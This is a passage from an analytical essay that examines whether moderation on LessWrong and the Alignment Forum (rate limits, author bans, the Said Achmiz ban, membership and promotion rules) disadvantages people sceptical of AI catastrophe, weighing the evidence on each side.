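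Raemon also replied to people who believe that readers downvote them for disagreeing. He wrote that this does happen, but that most people who complain of it have argued badly or repeated old points without answering the standard replies. In his experience, good contrarian posts usually get many upvotes, poor contrarian posts usually lose some karma, and poor posts that agree with the consensus usually gain some. If he is right, readers show stance bias by treating weak posts differently depending on which side the posts take. The rate limits add to this bias because they restrict people who write weak contrarian posts but not people who write equally weak posts that most readers agree with.

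In 2024 the moderators thought the limits had had a fairly small effect on the site, but they had published no measurements. They can also impose limits by hand, as they did with a group of users that year.

### Authors' control over their own comments

Authors can also moderate critics who comment on their posts, a power LessWrong introduced in 2018 with *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. Users with 100 karma could moderate comments on their Personal blogposts, and users with 2,000 could moderate comments on all their posts, including those on the front page. They could delete a comment with or without a public notice, remove a whole thread without trace, or ban a user from one post or from all their posts. Authors first had to choose one of three moderation styles. The mildest covers only obvious spam and trolling, while the harshest, "Reign of Terror", lets the author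 delete anything they find annoying or counterproductive.

The moderators hoped this would make good writers feel safe on the site. Habryka acknowledged that they also had in mind Yudkowsky, who was willing to republish his writing there only if he could delete comments. But Habryka said he already wanted to let authors moderate their own pages before he first discussed the new site with Yudkowsky.

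One user objected that people using these powers must judge their critics fairly just when they are most likely to be biased. The reply was that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which may get more attention than a comment deep in a thread. That option helps an established critic with a long argument much more than someone with a two-sentence correction, because people reading the original post may never learn that the correction exists. The objector also noted that a ban must affect criticism somewhat, or authors would gain nothing from it.

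Some bans have nothing to do with a commenter's ideas. One moderator mentioned a commenter who he believed had stolen money from another commenter, and thought the victim would find it very unpleasant to keep receiving that person's replies. He still worried that bans suppress criticism. A user suggested that authors could instead hide an unwelcome commenter from their own view, so that everyone else could still read the criticism. GreaterWrong, another website for reading LessWrong, already allows this.

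LessWrong now has a public log of deletions and bans, an idea that came from a user's objection to the 2018 rules. The log helps anyone who investigates an author, but casual readers won't know to look. If they see mostly friendly comments under an essay on AI doom, they can't tell from the comments whether the author has banned the people most likely to disagree.

Bans can also affect debates about the site's own rules. In 2023 some users suggested basing official guidelines on Duncan Sabien's essay on how to discuss things well. One of the people he had banned calculated that the users who couldn't comment on the essay had a combined karma about three times Sabien's. Habryka agreed that if the moderators adopted something like the essay, they should publish a new version with its own ban list.

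### The walled garden

Much of this system dates from 2023, when news about AI brought many new people to LessWrong. Traffic had doubled in a year, and the moderators thought the quality of new submissions had fallen. They announced in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and that users would need a little karma, probably 1 to 10 points, before they could vote. They compared LessWrong to a university, which has a place for beginners but doesn't admit everyone. They also said the site treats some questions as more settled than the rest of the internet does, so that people can move on to harder ones. Users could still challenge basic assumptions, but were expected to understand first why others held them.

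The reasoning goes back to an old essay by Yudkowsky about online communities as gardens. He argued that when a foolish but prolific newcomer arrives, the regulars spend their time correcting mistakes and the conversation gets worse. The members with the highest standards leave first, because they have the best alternatives, and their departure makes the conversation worse still. One user, however, doubted that weak writers can dominate strong ones when all have roughly the same right to take part. Strict moderation can also drive good people away, particularly those who disagree with the regulars and expect to lose any dispute about quality.

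In 2024 Habryka called LessWrong a "walled garden" in which nobody has a right to participate by default. When he decides whether to limit a user, he looks mainly at how they affect the discussion and pays little attention to how hard they are trying. He may limit someone whose comments aren't harmful but are less useful than most, because they make the good ones harder to find. He thinks moderators owe long-standing users an explanation, but mostly don't owe one to new users. He had spent hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback and found that it rarely improved their writing much, except when they were young or still learning English.

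He also rejects fixed laws. The moderators follow something closer to case law, in which earlier disputes guide later decisions, because people tend to push up against any clear line. This makes the rules harder for troublemakers to exploit, but it also leaves critics unsure in advance what is allowed and unable to show easily that a decision broke a rule. One restricted user argued that a complicated judgement nobody can write down is just a gut feeling, and will fail on subjects the moderators don't understand.

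Habryka says he tries hard not to build an echo chamber, and that he sets a higher bar for restricting people who disagree with him than for people who agree. But he does judge how people reason, and he thinks LessWrong is probably the wrong place for those who argue from authority, dislike speaking in probabilities, can't hold several conflicting models in mind, or resist breaking things down into mechanisms. Although a sceptic can meet all of these standards and some pessimists don't, many serious objections to AI doom come from people who distrust numerical probabilities for events without precedent. A moderator who treats that distrust as poor reasoning could exclude them without considering whether their conclusion is right.

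## Have moderators restricted people for their opinions?

LessWrong's two best-documented moderation disputes don't show moderators restricting anyone for doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe. In spring 2024 moderators limited how often a group of users could comment, and one of those users checked whether opinions about AI explained who was limited. In 2025 moderators banned Said Achmiz, a persistent critic of other people's posts who hardly ever wrote about AI. The ban raises more concern about how moderators treat criticism of the way the site is run.

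### The rate limits of spring 2024

Besides the automatic limits, the moderators were testing a new way to find users who might be lowering the quality of discussion. The software flagged people who had received several downvotes from "senior" users on comments with negative scores. The moderator kave thought the threshold was five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma, on comments from the past year. Kave and Habryka reviewed the flagged cases, and Habryka decided whom to limit.

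Moderators imposed some limit in 60% of the flagged cases. Kave said the rule didn't have "an amazing track record so far". Habryka agreed, but still found it useful for drawing his attention to people. That moderators chose no limit in the other 40% of cases counts against the flag, but it also suggests that the review was more than a formality.

Even if moderators review flagged users fairly, they can restrict one side more often when the votes behind the flags are biased. Suppose 100 sceptics and 100 pessimists write equally weak comments, and downvotes from senior users lead the software to flag 30 of the sceptics but only 15 of the pessimists. If moderators then limit 60% of the flagged users in each group, they will limit 18 sceptics and 9 pessimists without having considered anyone's opinion. Requiring a negative score doesn't add much protection, because five ordinary downvotes from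 users with more than 1,000 karma remove 10 points, which is enough by itself to push many comments below zero.

Gerald Monroe, one of the limited users, objected that the rule counted comments people had written before it existed. The site also showed these users no explanation when they tried to comment. Kave said the moderators had explained the limits to those who asked, and conceded that they probably should have built a way to tell everyone.

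### Monroe's count

Monroe, who was under his third restriction, skimmed the comments of the other users listed as limited. He considers the people who run LessWrong "doomers", so he expected the users' views on AI to explain their limits. But of about fifteen users he described, he labelled four as doomers too. He traced four of the limits to a single heavily downvoted comment each, and one of those comments was about AI. He could find no reason for another four limits.

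This is good evidence against the claim that moderators limit only sceptics. It doesn't show whether sceptics are more likely to be limited, because Monroe didn't know how many people on each side were commenting. For example, if 800 pessimists and 100 sceptics commented regularly, and moderators limited four pessimists and two sceptics, the list would contain twice as many pessimists even though sceptics were four times as likely to be limited (2% versus 0.5%). Even that difference wouldn't prove bias if the sceptics had written worse comments.

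The count has other problems. Monroe assigned the labels himself after a quick look, and for most users he recorded no clear position on AI catastrophe. He left out several people with negative total karma because he thought the reason for their limits was obvious. If readers had downvoted some of them for their opinions, he excluded cases he was looking for. One person who had been on the list said their limit lasted only a day and followed an argument, so the list may have mixed automatic limits with ones moderators imposed.

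A better test would compare the limited users with the flagged users whom moderators left alone. Both groups had annoyed senior voters, so a difference between them would reveal more about the moderators' own choices. If moderators limited 75% of flagged sceptics and 45% of flagged pessimists for similar comments, they would need to explain the difference. Monroe's list contained only people under a limit, and it was so short that even a large difference could have arisen by chance.

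Moderators gave Monroe only general reasons for his own restrictions. Before the 2024 wave, Raemon had limited him to one comment and one post a week for three months. Raemon said no single comment deserved this, but Monroe wrote a lot and the overall pattern made discussions worse. The automatic system had flagged him several times, and two users outside the team had complained. In a private message, moderators told him that, judging by the votes and their own impression, most people didn't seem to find his comments helpful enough. Monroe asked for examples he could learn from and says he never got any.

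He also said that other people had received an identical message, and cited *lw account restricted ok for me but not sure about lesswrong*, an earlier complaint by another limited user. In the discussion of that complaint, a moderator explained that questions from confused beginners can distract from a conversation meant for advanced readers. This is a reasonable concern, but a sceptic's main objection can look like a beginner's question. Someone might ask "Why would an AI want to avoid being switched off?" because they have never read the standard answers, or because they have read them all and think they fail. Sceptics can show which they mean by explaining why they think the standard answers fail.

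### Can moderators judge reasoning and ignore conclusions?

Habryka told the limited users that his authority as head of LessWrong extends only to protecting its shared way of reasoning, not to enforcing his own beliefs about particular subjects. He wants users to complain if moderators restrict someone for an opinion that seems wrong but that the person reached by fairly sane methods.

Some cases are easy to judge by this standard. Suppose one commenter argues that AI is safe because most professors aren't worried, and another argues that it is deadly because Yudkowsky is worried. A moderator can object to both as arguments from authority without having an opinion about AI. A moderator can likewise object when someone misquotes an opponent or ignores a reply, which nearly everyone considers faults.

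Judging people's reasoning separately from their opinions is much harder when they disagree about the method itself. In the discussion of his limit, Monroe argued that physicists can justify complicated theories because they have precise, repeatable experiments. People who forecast the effects of AI have no data from the future, so he thought only their simplest models could be justified. If he is right, a twelve-step argument for AI doom is weak no matter how carefully its author explains each step. But Habryka wants LessWrong users to break problems down into mechanisms, and by that standard Monroe's rule could look like an excuse to ignore the details. Each could sincerely accuse the other of reasoning badly, and their methods would largely determine their conclusions about AI.

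Suppose 40% of sceptics and 5% of pessimists share Monroe's distrust of detailed models. If moderators restricted everyone who argued this way, they would restrict eight times as large a share of sceptics as of pessimists, even if they applied the rule consistently. This would be a legitimate filter for quality if the distrust is a mistake and stance bias if it isn't, and moderators can't decide which without taking a side in the argument about AI.

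Habryka doesn't claim to be neutral about methods of reasoning, and a forum may reasonably prefer some to others. But his promise to tolerate opinions therefore protects opinions about the world much more than opinions about how to reason.

There is little sign that Monroe was limited for his views on modelling. Another user replied that he hadn't addressed their comment, and pointed out that the moderators had given this habit as one reason for his limit. Failing to address what someone wrote is a fault whichever modelling method one prefers. But outsiders can't easily check whether Monroe did it often, because he says the moderators never told him which comments they meant.

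### The ban on Said Achmiz

Achmiz had commented on LessWrong since 2010 and helped build GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading it. Many of his comments asked an author for a definition or an example, or pointed out an apparent contradiction. Some readers thought he forced people to get their arguments in order, while others found that he made posting miserable.

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) announced a three-year ban and described how he thought Achmiz's exchanges with authors typically went. Achmiz would ask a brief question that made the author look careless. The author would write a long answer, which Achmiz would dismiss as inadequate. If someone asked what standard he was applying, he would say he was only discussing the subject and wasn't judging anyone. Eventually the author would give up, and might never post again.

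Habryka guessed that answering a criticism well takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, a critic who spends an hour writing short questions creates five hours of work for authors. This imbalance needn't be a problem when people trust each other, but he thought a hostile critic could use it to wear down almost any author, however good the post.

Habryka suspected that voting made matters worse. He believed that most readers have left by about the third reply, and that the remaining voters are mainly moderators and a few very active users who take a strong interest in Achmiz. If the moderators don't vote, Achmiz's replies gain points and the author's lose them, so the author may mistake the opinion of a handful of people for that of the whole site. Habryka hadn't looked at the individual votes and said he wasn't confident about this.

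Moderators had been warning Achmiz since about 2017. In 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka considered asking a panel of independent judges to decide whether to ban him, but doubted that they would put in enough work and preferred to take personal responsibility. Achmiz could publish a response, but there was no formal appeal. Users who objected strongly enough could try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace Habryka.

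Habryka also borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. To deter an offence, the punishment must exceed the gain divided by the probability of being caught, so an offence that moderators catch one time in five needs a punishment more than five times the gain. Habryka thought hostility disguised as a question was especially hard to catch and therefore called for a harsher response than open hostility.

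One commenter replied that it is also easy to see such offences where none exist, and that harsh punishments make those mistakes worse. Habryka agreed that his calculation had left out false positives. The omission matters for all critics, because "What is your evidence for this?" looks the same whether the person wants to know or to humiliate the author.

Achmiz answered that Habryka had described a disagreement about how to run a forum as if it were a failure to learn. He denied refusing to put in effort, and pointed out that he had written almost 6,000 more words in the discussion Habryka cited. Habryka had also compared him to someone who disrupts a seminar with easily answered questions, and Achmiz invited readers to count how many of his requests for examples authors had answered easily. The count probably wouldn't have ended the argument, because a low number would support Achmiz's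 view that the posts lacked evidence but also fit Habryka's complaint that the questions took too much work to answer.

### Did he drive authors away?

Habryka wrote that many top authors named Achmiz as a main reason for not wanting to post or comment on LessWrong. Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts for the site, investigated this claim in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), an 18,000-word attack on the ban.

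In an earlier discussion, Habryka had named five people, including himself, and added that there were "dozens of others". Scott Alexander, one of the five, told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Habryka replied that he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz in about 2019. Alexander didn't remember this but said he trusted Habryka. Another of the five, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz turned positive once he learned that Achmiz was being disagreeable on purpose.

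Benjamin Hoffman wasn't on that list, but Habryka's announcement used Hoffman's quarrel with Achmiz as an example. In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, Hoffman denied that the conflict was a major reason he had stopped using the site. But he called Achmiz annoying, insulting and rude in a passage that Habryka quoted.

Other testimony supports the moderators. Duncan Sabien said in 2023 that he had published an essay elsewhere to keep Achmiz out of the discussion. Elizabeth van Nostrand, another established author, thought it would be good if Achmiz left. Raemon could recall complaints from seven users outside the moderation team who each had at least 2,000 karma. One said they had left because of Achmiz, and three or four said behaviour like his made them participate less or avoid important conversations.

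So Achmiz clearly put off several valued contributors. The claim that he put off "many top authors" goes further than the public evidence, and Davis found only one unambiguous case, Sabien's. Habryka said he would have imposed the ban even if nobody had complained, because he had seen enough of Achmiz's comments himself. Davis objected that prominent authors would probably complain if Achmiz were so harmful, so a lack of complaints should count against Habryka's theory. This is a fair point, but if Raemon remembers correctly, there were complaints.

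Davis also argued that a sitewide ban was unnecessary because authors could already ban people from their own posts, and eight had banned Achmiz. Anna Salamon, who used to run the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills, would also have tried to rely on those bans. She liked having Achmiz on the site, but supported the moderators' right to decide. She suggested that individual bans might not be enough because an author might recognise the problem only after a long and exhausting exchange. She thought one solution would be to ban him from everyone's posts by default and let authors who wanted his criticism invite him back.

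### Criticism of the moderators

The most direct evidence that opinions mattered is how the moderators responded to what Achmiz wrote about authors who ban their critics. According to Habryka's announcement, Achmiz claimed that authors could only use their moderation powers in bad faith and deserved social punishment for it. The moderators told him to stop and gave him the three-month limit. Habryka said Achmiz behaved better for a few months and then did it again, which was one reason for the ban.

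Achmiz replied that he had only argued for his views and had never called on anyone to do anything. Davis examined the comments and found them reasonable. In some, Achmiz argued that the power to ban commenters lets authors suppress criticism. In others, he used his own page to say that he could no longer reply in a discussion, or to post a comment that an author's ban had blocked.

The argument that author bans suppress criticism is an opinion about site policy, and several other users share it. If moderators had banned Achmiz only for making that argument, they would have punished dissent. But Habryka also said that Achmiz and others had called an author a coward for banning him. Authors may hesitate to ban users if they expect public insults each time. The moderators therefore had a legitimate reason to intervene, but they treated general criticism of author bans and pressure on individual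 authors as parts of one offence. This leaves other critics unsure how much they may say.

Another incident involved no insults. After the ban, a user called Sting asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away. The post had 48 karma from 19 votes. Habryka removed it from the site's listings and moved it to the comments under his announcement. He wanted to keep a series of separate posts from reopening the dispute, which he expected would take another 100 hours or more of his time. He described moving discussions as fairly routine. With an AI model's help, Davis looked through the 80 unlisted posts he could find and found no other case of moderators unlisting an established user's own post over the author's objections.

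This is the clearest example in either dispute of moderators making a critical text harder to find. The question challenged a factual claim Habryka had made, voters liked it, and Habryka decided where it should appear. People could still read and answer it under the announcement. The moderators also let Davis publish his much longer attack as a separate post, which had a positive score even though many comments disagreed with it.

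Davis had received his own warning in July 2025, after accusing the moderators of pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying". Habryka told him that language like this would get him banned if he used it elsewhere on the site. Davis concluded that critics get in trouble whatever tone they use, because moderators treat a polite but pointed question as passive aggression and also punish open scorn. He thought the real offence was having a low opinion of the wrong people.

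That conclusion goes too far, because a critic has other choices. "Your second premise is false, and you haven't answered the objection to it" contains no insult, veiled or open. But under Habryka's announcement, users are also partly responsible for meanings that many others find in their comments, even meanings they deny intending, so a critic who chooses words carefully could still break the rule. He wrote that moderators need some authority to act on the "vibe" of a comment without a complete explanation of what produced it.

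Vaniver, a member of Lightcone's board, defended the ban in the comments on Davis's post. He said that the moderators still care about truth but also consider how a critic's manner affects whether others contribute. He cited the early Royal Society, the British scientific society, whose members he thought made progress partly because they took courtesy and each other's feelings seriously. Davis replied that people can learn to cope with criticism and that a forum about rationality should encourage them to.

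Both were making claims about what produces good discussion, and their evidence was mostly personal testimony. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI employee, said LessWrong had become less valuable to her in the year since the ban, though she didn't know how much of the decline the ban had caused. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor, had predicted that discouraging quick criticism would produce less criticism, not better criticism. A frequent critic announced they were closing their account in protest. But another user said they commented more now that Achmiz couldn't reply, and a former reader who attributed about an eighth of their decision to leave to him was now more likely to return.

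One user connected the ban to AI. They had spent about a year and a half with people who held strange beliefs about language models, and wanted to write up those beliefs so that somebody would check them. Each time they considered posting, they expected readers to downvote the post without engaging, and thought "but Said got banned". Habryka replied that Achmiz probably wouldn't have answered such a post anyway, because he had almost never commented on AI. Habryka's reply doesn't remove the discouragement, because the user took the ban as a sign of how much criticism the site wanted.

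The ban could affect sceptics more directly through the precedent it set. Habryka wrote that people who ask many questions probably do more harm than good if few of the questions are valuable in the moderators' judgment. Suppose a sceptic asks for evidence under thirty posts about AI doom, and a pessimist asks under thirty sceptical posts how the author can be sure that AI is safe. The same rule applies to both, but a moderator who expects catastrophe may well find the pessimist's questions more valuable.

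## Who is admitted to the Alignment Forum, and are sceptics among them?

An administrator must make someone a member of the Alignment Forum before they can post there without review, whereas LessWrong's moderators mostly decide whom to keep out.

Administrators usually choose new members instead of waiting for applications. The AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ says the best way to be chosen is to publish a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong and join the discussions there. If members keep promoting someone's writing, the administrators may offer that person membership. Doing alignment research for a living, even very well, isn't enough. The FAQ says an offer is likely only after several existing members are excited to see a person's work.

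In the forum's early years, one administrator described three ways to become a member. People could write good comments on LessWrong that members promoted, be alignment researchers whose name and work the administrator already knew and liked, or attend an event whose participants the team thought should be members. Before one such event, a writing day at a MIRI summer programme, the administrator went through a pile of old applications and approved three or four people. The administrator found it hard to say what kind of comment was good enough.

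None of these routes involves a question about how dangerous AI is, but two of them favour people the administrators have already met or heard of.

Members can post and comment without review, and they can promote other people's writing. Their votes also count towards the forum's karma score, which is separate from LessWrong's, so having 5,000 points on LessWrong doesn't give a critic any of these powers.

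In August 2021 the forum gave its membership as 50 to 100, and it doesn't seem to have updated that figure since. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Even if there were only 300 contributors and 100 of them were members, two-thirds were not. Sceptics can therefore have their writing on the forum without being members, but someone inside the forum has to approve each post or comment.

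Most of those insiders have a professional interest in the problem. According to the FAQ, the members worked at or with organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. A board that includes representatives of the main alignment organisations oversees major decisions. This is normal for a specialist forum, but it leaves people who think the whole field is a mistake with no obvious representative.

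### How promotion worked in practice

Any member could promote a comment from LessWrong, but in the early years only eight people could promote someone else's post. They included Habryka, Shah, Vaniver and the MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Other members could press a button to suggest a post. Vaniver usually dealt with the suggestions and had the final say.

Comments could also reach the Alignment Forum automatically. If a member replied there to a comment that had appeared only on LessWrong, the software copied the comment across with the reply. This can help critics, because a member who wants to rebut a sceptic in front of other researchers has to let them see the sceptic's comment too. Comments that members ignore stay on LessWrong, and these may include good objections that nobody knows how to answer.

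Whether a post was promoted depended more on luck. One non-member complained that their comparison of decision theories had been promoted but three other posts they thought more relevant had not. They couldn't tell whether every moderator had read and rejected the three or nobody had looked. An administrator thought the second was more likely. One person who could promote posts admitted doing it "pretty haphazardly" and wasn't sure they had ever promoted a post they hadn't known about before it came out.

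This could put sceptics at a disadvantage even if nobody objects to their opinions. People usually know about a post in advance because the author is a colleague or has sent them a draft. Suppose moderators promote 40% of good posts by authors they know and 10% of good posts by strangers. If they know 80% of the pessimists who write good posts but only 40% of the sceptics, they will promote 34% of the pessimists' posts and 22% of the sceptics'. This difference would look like hostility to sceptics, even if the moderators had never considered anyone's conclusion.

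It also means that the absence of a post from the forum is weak evidence that anyone rejected it.

### Three applications without an answer

Peter Hase, a PhD student working on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside AI models, made a detailed complaint about membership in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021). He wrote that he had applied three times and never got a reply. About six months after his first application, he learned how people become members, but only because his collaborator, Owen Shen, was a member and knew a moderator.

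Hase and Shen had meanwhile written a long review of interpretability research, summarising 70 papers. A moderator suggested publishing it on LessWrong first and letting the moderators promote it. They declined, and Hase explained that he thought newcomers would see LessWrong as a site about rationality. Shen posted the review on the Alignment Forum under both their names. Hase wasn't a member, so he couldn't answer comments there, and Shen had to do it. Afterwards a moderator told them that Hase still wouldn't be made a member, and then that nobody was in charge of admitting people.

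Hase worried that a system based so heavily on personal trust could look like an "old boys' club". He wasn't complaining as a sceptic, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone disliked his views.

An administrator apologised in a long reply. Co-authors had been unable to reply because of a bug, which the administrator promised to fix that week. The application form warned that the forum accepted very few people, and the team used applications to inform its next round of invitations. The administrator accepted that the forum should have made this clearer to applicants.

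The administrator also defended the closed design. Nearly all the researchers the team consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because most open forums are so bad. They valued this one because they could trust the quality of what they found there. The administrator compared a member to a curator more than to an author, since every member can decide what others see. Non-members could comment on LessWrong, where they could get answers immediately, and somebody would usually copy a good comment to the Alignment Forum within a day.

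The first argument is strong. If the best researchers would have stayed away from an open forum, opening it would not have helped critics reach them.

The comparison with curators is less convincing. One member replied that they had occasionally promoted comments but never other people's posts, and didn't think of curation as something members did. The administrator said that a few members did almost all of it, but that the bar had to be high because any member could do it. That is a good reason to be careful about who can promote, but not to let only those people post directly. The administrators could have let a few hundred people post and left promotion to the 50 to 100 they trusted most.

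The last argument applies only to people who know about LessWrong. One regular user of the Alignment Forum hadn't realised that comments were regularly copied from there. Visitors who weren't logged in could type a comment under a post, but the site asked them to log in when they pressed "submit", and for non-members the comment box then vanished with the text in it. The administrator called this a terrible experience and promised to fix it. A sceptical professor who followed a link to the forum and lost a careful objection this way would probably not have come back, and might well have concluded that the forum didn't want objections.

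Someone who helped design the system wrote that the standard for membership had to be high and hard to explain, because it is difficult to know who would make a good member. The designers tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, but the same person wrote, "Obviously this is not working very well at all."

The administrator told Hase that the team had considered him and decided he didn't meet the bar, but that it might have a "blindspot" about his field. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science journals, so much of their work appeared where the moderators weren't looking. The administrator thought the team might later feel silly for having turned him down.

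By late 2025 interpretability had become so fashionable that critics complained about the attention it got, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. So the administrators may have undervalued a whole research area mainly because they didn't read much of it. Sceptical academics often publish in the same places as interpretability researchers, so the administrators could miss their work without disliking its conclusions.

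### The review queue

In the exchange with Hase, the administrator at first argued against letting non-members submit work directly. He or she said that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff, and that authors might spend dozens of hours on a post only to learn that the forum didn't want it. Hase replied that people who can put up with getting no reason would hardly be angrier about getting a one-sentence reason, as long as they knew not to expect more.

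The forum introduced a queue in August 2021, and its rules follow his suggestion closely:

1. A non-member submits a post or comment on the Alignment Forum.
2. The software publishes it on LessWrong at once, where anyone can read and answer it.
3. Within three days, the administrators decide whether to accept it on the Alignment Forum as well.
4. If they reject it, they send the author at least one sentence of explanation.

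This was an improvement for sceptics who don't know any members. They no longer have to hope that one notices them, and they should at least find out that someone has considered them.

It is still hard to check whether the administrators treat both sides alike. The FAQ doesn't give an acceptance rate, and the promised one-sentence explanation could be as vague as "not a good fit for the forum", which wouldn't tell a rejected sceptic what to change. Testing for stance bias would require the rejected submissions and the reasons given, sorted by the position each submission took.

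The administrators may also take into account the reaction on LessWrong. If LessWrong's readers are biased against a post, that bias could affect both its karma and the decision about the Alignment Forum. But the FAQ's example is a post that several Alignment Forum members are discussing, which suggests that administrators consider who is interested as well as the karma score. A sceptical post that drew long replies from several members would easily meet that test, even if the replies were critical.

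### Are any of the members sceptics?

The table lists seven well-known people who have publicly challenged parts of the pessimists' case. For most of them, public evidence doesn't settle whether they are members. Having a post on the forum doesn't prove membership, because most people with posts there aren't members, as the administrator told Hase.

| Person | View of AI risk | Member of the Alignment Forum? |
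|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Works to reduce the risk but rejects much of the pessimists' case | Yes, and had the power to promote posts |
| Paul Christiano | Takes the risk seriously but thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic | Almost certainly |
| Alex Turner | Works on alignment but rejects several standard arguments for catastrophe | Not established |
| Katja Grace | Has published a long list of counterarguments but supports slowing AI down | Not established |
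| Quintin Pope | Sceptic who argues that AI systems are fairly easy to control | Not established |
| Nora Belrose | Sceptic who has argued the same with Pope | Not established |
| Matthew Barnett | Doubts the usual arguments for catastrophe and favours fast AI progress | Not established |

It is safe to infer that Christiano is a member, because the FAQ lists ARC among the organisations members come from and recommends a series of his posts as one of four introductions to the field. Another of the four is by Shah, so newcomers who follow the forum's advice will read two authors who disagree with Yudkowsky on many points.

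Neither Christiano nor Shah is a sceptic, though, since both have spent years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. Only Pope, Belrose and Barnett fit the label well, and none of them is confirmed as a member. Their membership would be good evidence that administrators admit sceptics, but the lack of confirmation isn't evidence that anyone turned them down, because they may never have wanted to join. Any of the seven may also appear on the forum, since one promoted comment is enough to put a person there.

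Work by at least one clear sceptic has appeared on the forum. Pope and Turner published their "shard theory", an account of how people and AI systems come to value things, there in 2022. The theory undermines some arguments for catastrophe, but they presented it as research on how learning works, which is close to what the forum's early users said they most wanted to read. A direct attack on the case for AI doom might have met more resistance.

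Being a member with full powers doesn't necessarily make a dissenter feel at home. In 2019 Shah said that most people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum shared assumptions about AI safety that he didn't hold. He wouldn't define their outlook exactly, but called it "viewpoint X" and associated it with five habits:

- concentrating on extremely superintelligent AI
- describing AI systems by their utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how desirable it is
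- expecting every idea to connect, step by step, to a complete solution
- wanting exact answers more than methods that still work when something goes slightly wrong
- looking for ways a system could fail, as computer security experts do

Shah objected mainly to the second and fourth. He looked through about 20 recent posts on the Alignment Forum, leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, and thought every one came from viewpoint X. He had written the first two parts of his own series of posts to help readers with that viewpoint understand the third, which gave his actual view. Those readers upvoted the third part less.

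Shah was discouraged from writing there because few people thought as he did, though no rule stopped him from writing whatever he liked. He expected that critical comments from people who held viewpoint X often wouldn't help him, but that he would feel obliged to answer them. He could talk to people who understood his view at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. He also said that some machine learning researchers who cared about safety deliberately avoided arguing with people who held viewpoint X.

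That was Shah's own classification of a small number of posts, made in the forum's first year, and someone with viewpoint X might have sorted them differently. The person he was talking to pointed out that many MIRI researchers had already moved away from the third habit. The forum has probably changed since then, and Shah's team now advertises jobs there. But his experience suggests that counting the dissenters on a membership list would overestimate how much dissent the forum gets, because people who feel outnumbered may write less.

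### How trust can favour shared premises

Sceptics would probably be rare on the Alignment Forum even if its administrators were perfectly fair. The main way in is to produce a lot of excellent alignment research, and someone who thinks the danger is tiny has little reason to spend years on it. Such a person may also find it harder to get paid, because most organisations in the field depend on donors who are worried about the risk. Transformer reports that one such donor, the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

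Disagreement over premises can further affect who is admitted. Suppose that ten members read a candidate's work and the administrators invite anyone who excites at least three of them. Suppose also that each member has a 30% chance of being excited by a candidate who shares the members' premises, but a 15% chance for an equally good candidate who rejects them, perhaps because members find that work less useful for their own projects.

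The chance that at least three of the ten are excited is about 62% for the first candidate and 18% for the second, the dissenter. The dissenter was half as likely to excite each member but less than a third as likely to get in, so requiring several enthusiastic members magnifies the effect of a mild preference. The real numbers are unknown, and the effect could favour dissenters if members find a clever opponent more exciting than another ally.

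No member in this example is doing anything wrong. A researcher trying to catch deceptive models can immediately use a new method for catching them. A paper arguing that deceptive models are unlikely to exist might be worth more, since it could save the researcher years of wasted work, but it doesn't help with the next experiment.

The forum's stated purpose has a similar effect. According to the FAQ, the forum exists above all because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. The founders, quoted in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, wrote that their first priority was "obviously to avert catastrophic outcomes" from such AI. A member can sincerely conclude that an essay rejecting the whole concern doesn't serve that purpose.

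Sceptics can improve their chances of admission by choosing their subject. In the survey of 34 early users, discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1 out of 5, almost as high as new research, while ordinary forecasting of when AI will reach human level scored 2.2. So a sceptic who argues that a popular research programme rests on a false assumption about training fits what those users wanted better than one who argues that dangerous AI is 50 years away.

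Members may also share a rule about the burden of proof. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that independent groups assume each major safety result is wrong and try to disprove it. It quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". This organised scepticism is aimed at people who say AI is safe.

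The rule makes sense for deciding whether to release a powerful model, because wrongly calling it safe could be far worse than wrongly calling it dangerous. It makes much less sense for judging essays, because the stakes don't affect whether an argument is valid. A member who applies the rule to both will demand more from a sceptical essay than from an equally good pessimistic one, which would be stance bias, though the member would experience it as caution.

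Checking strangers also takes effort. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that someone he knows is "just so much easier" to deal with, while he has to vet a random applicant. The Alignment Forum's administrators have the same problem and less time to spend on it. Many alignment researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area share offices, houses and friends. A sceptic outside these circles has to earn through published work some of the trust that others can gain by socialising.

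### What Ahmed and colleagues observed

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, and four colleagues studied the AI safety community in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024). They began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field, shortly before his business collapsed. The study covered web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. They argued that building the community and producing its research helped sustain each other.

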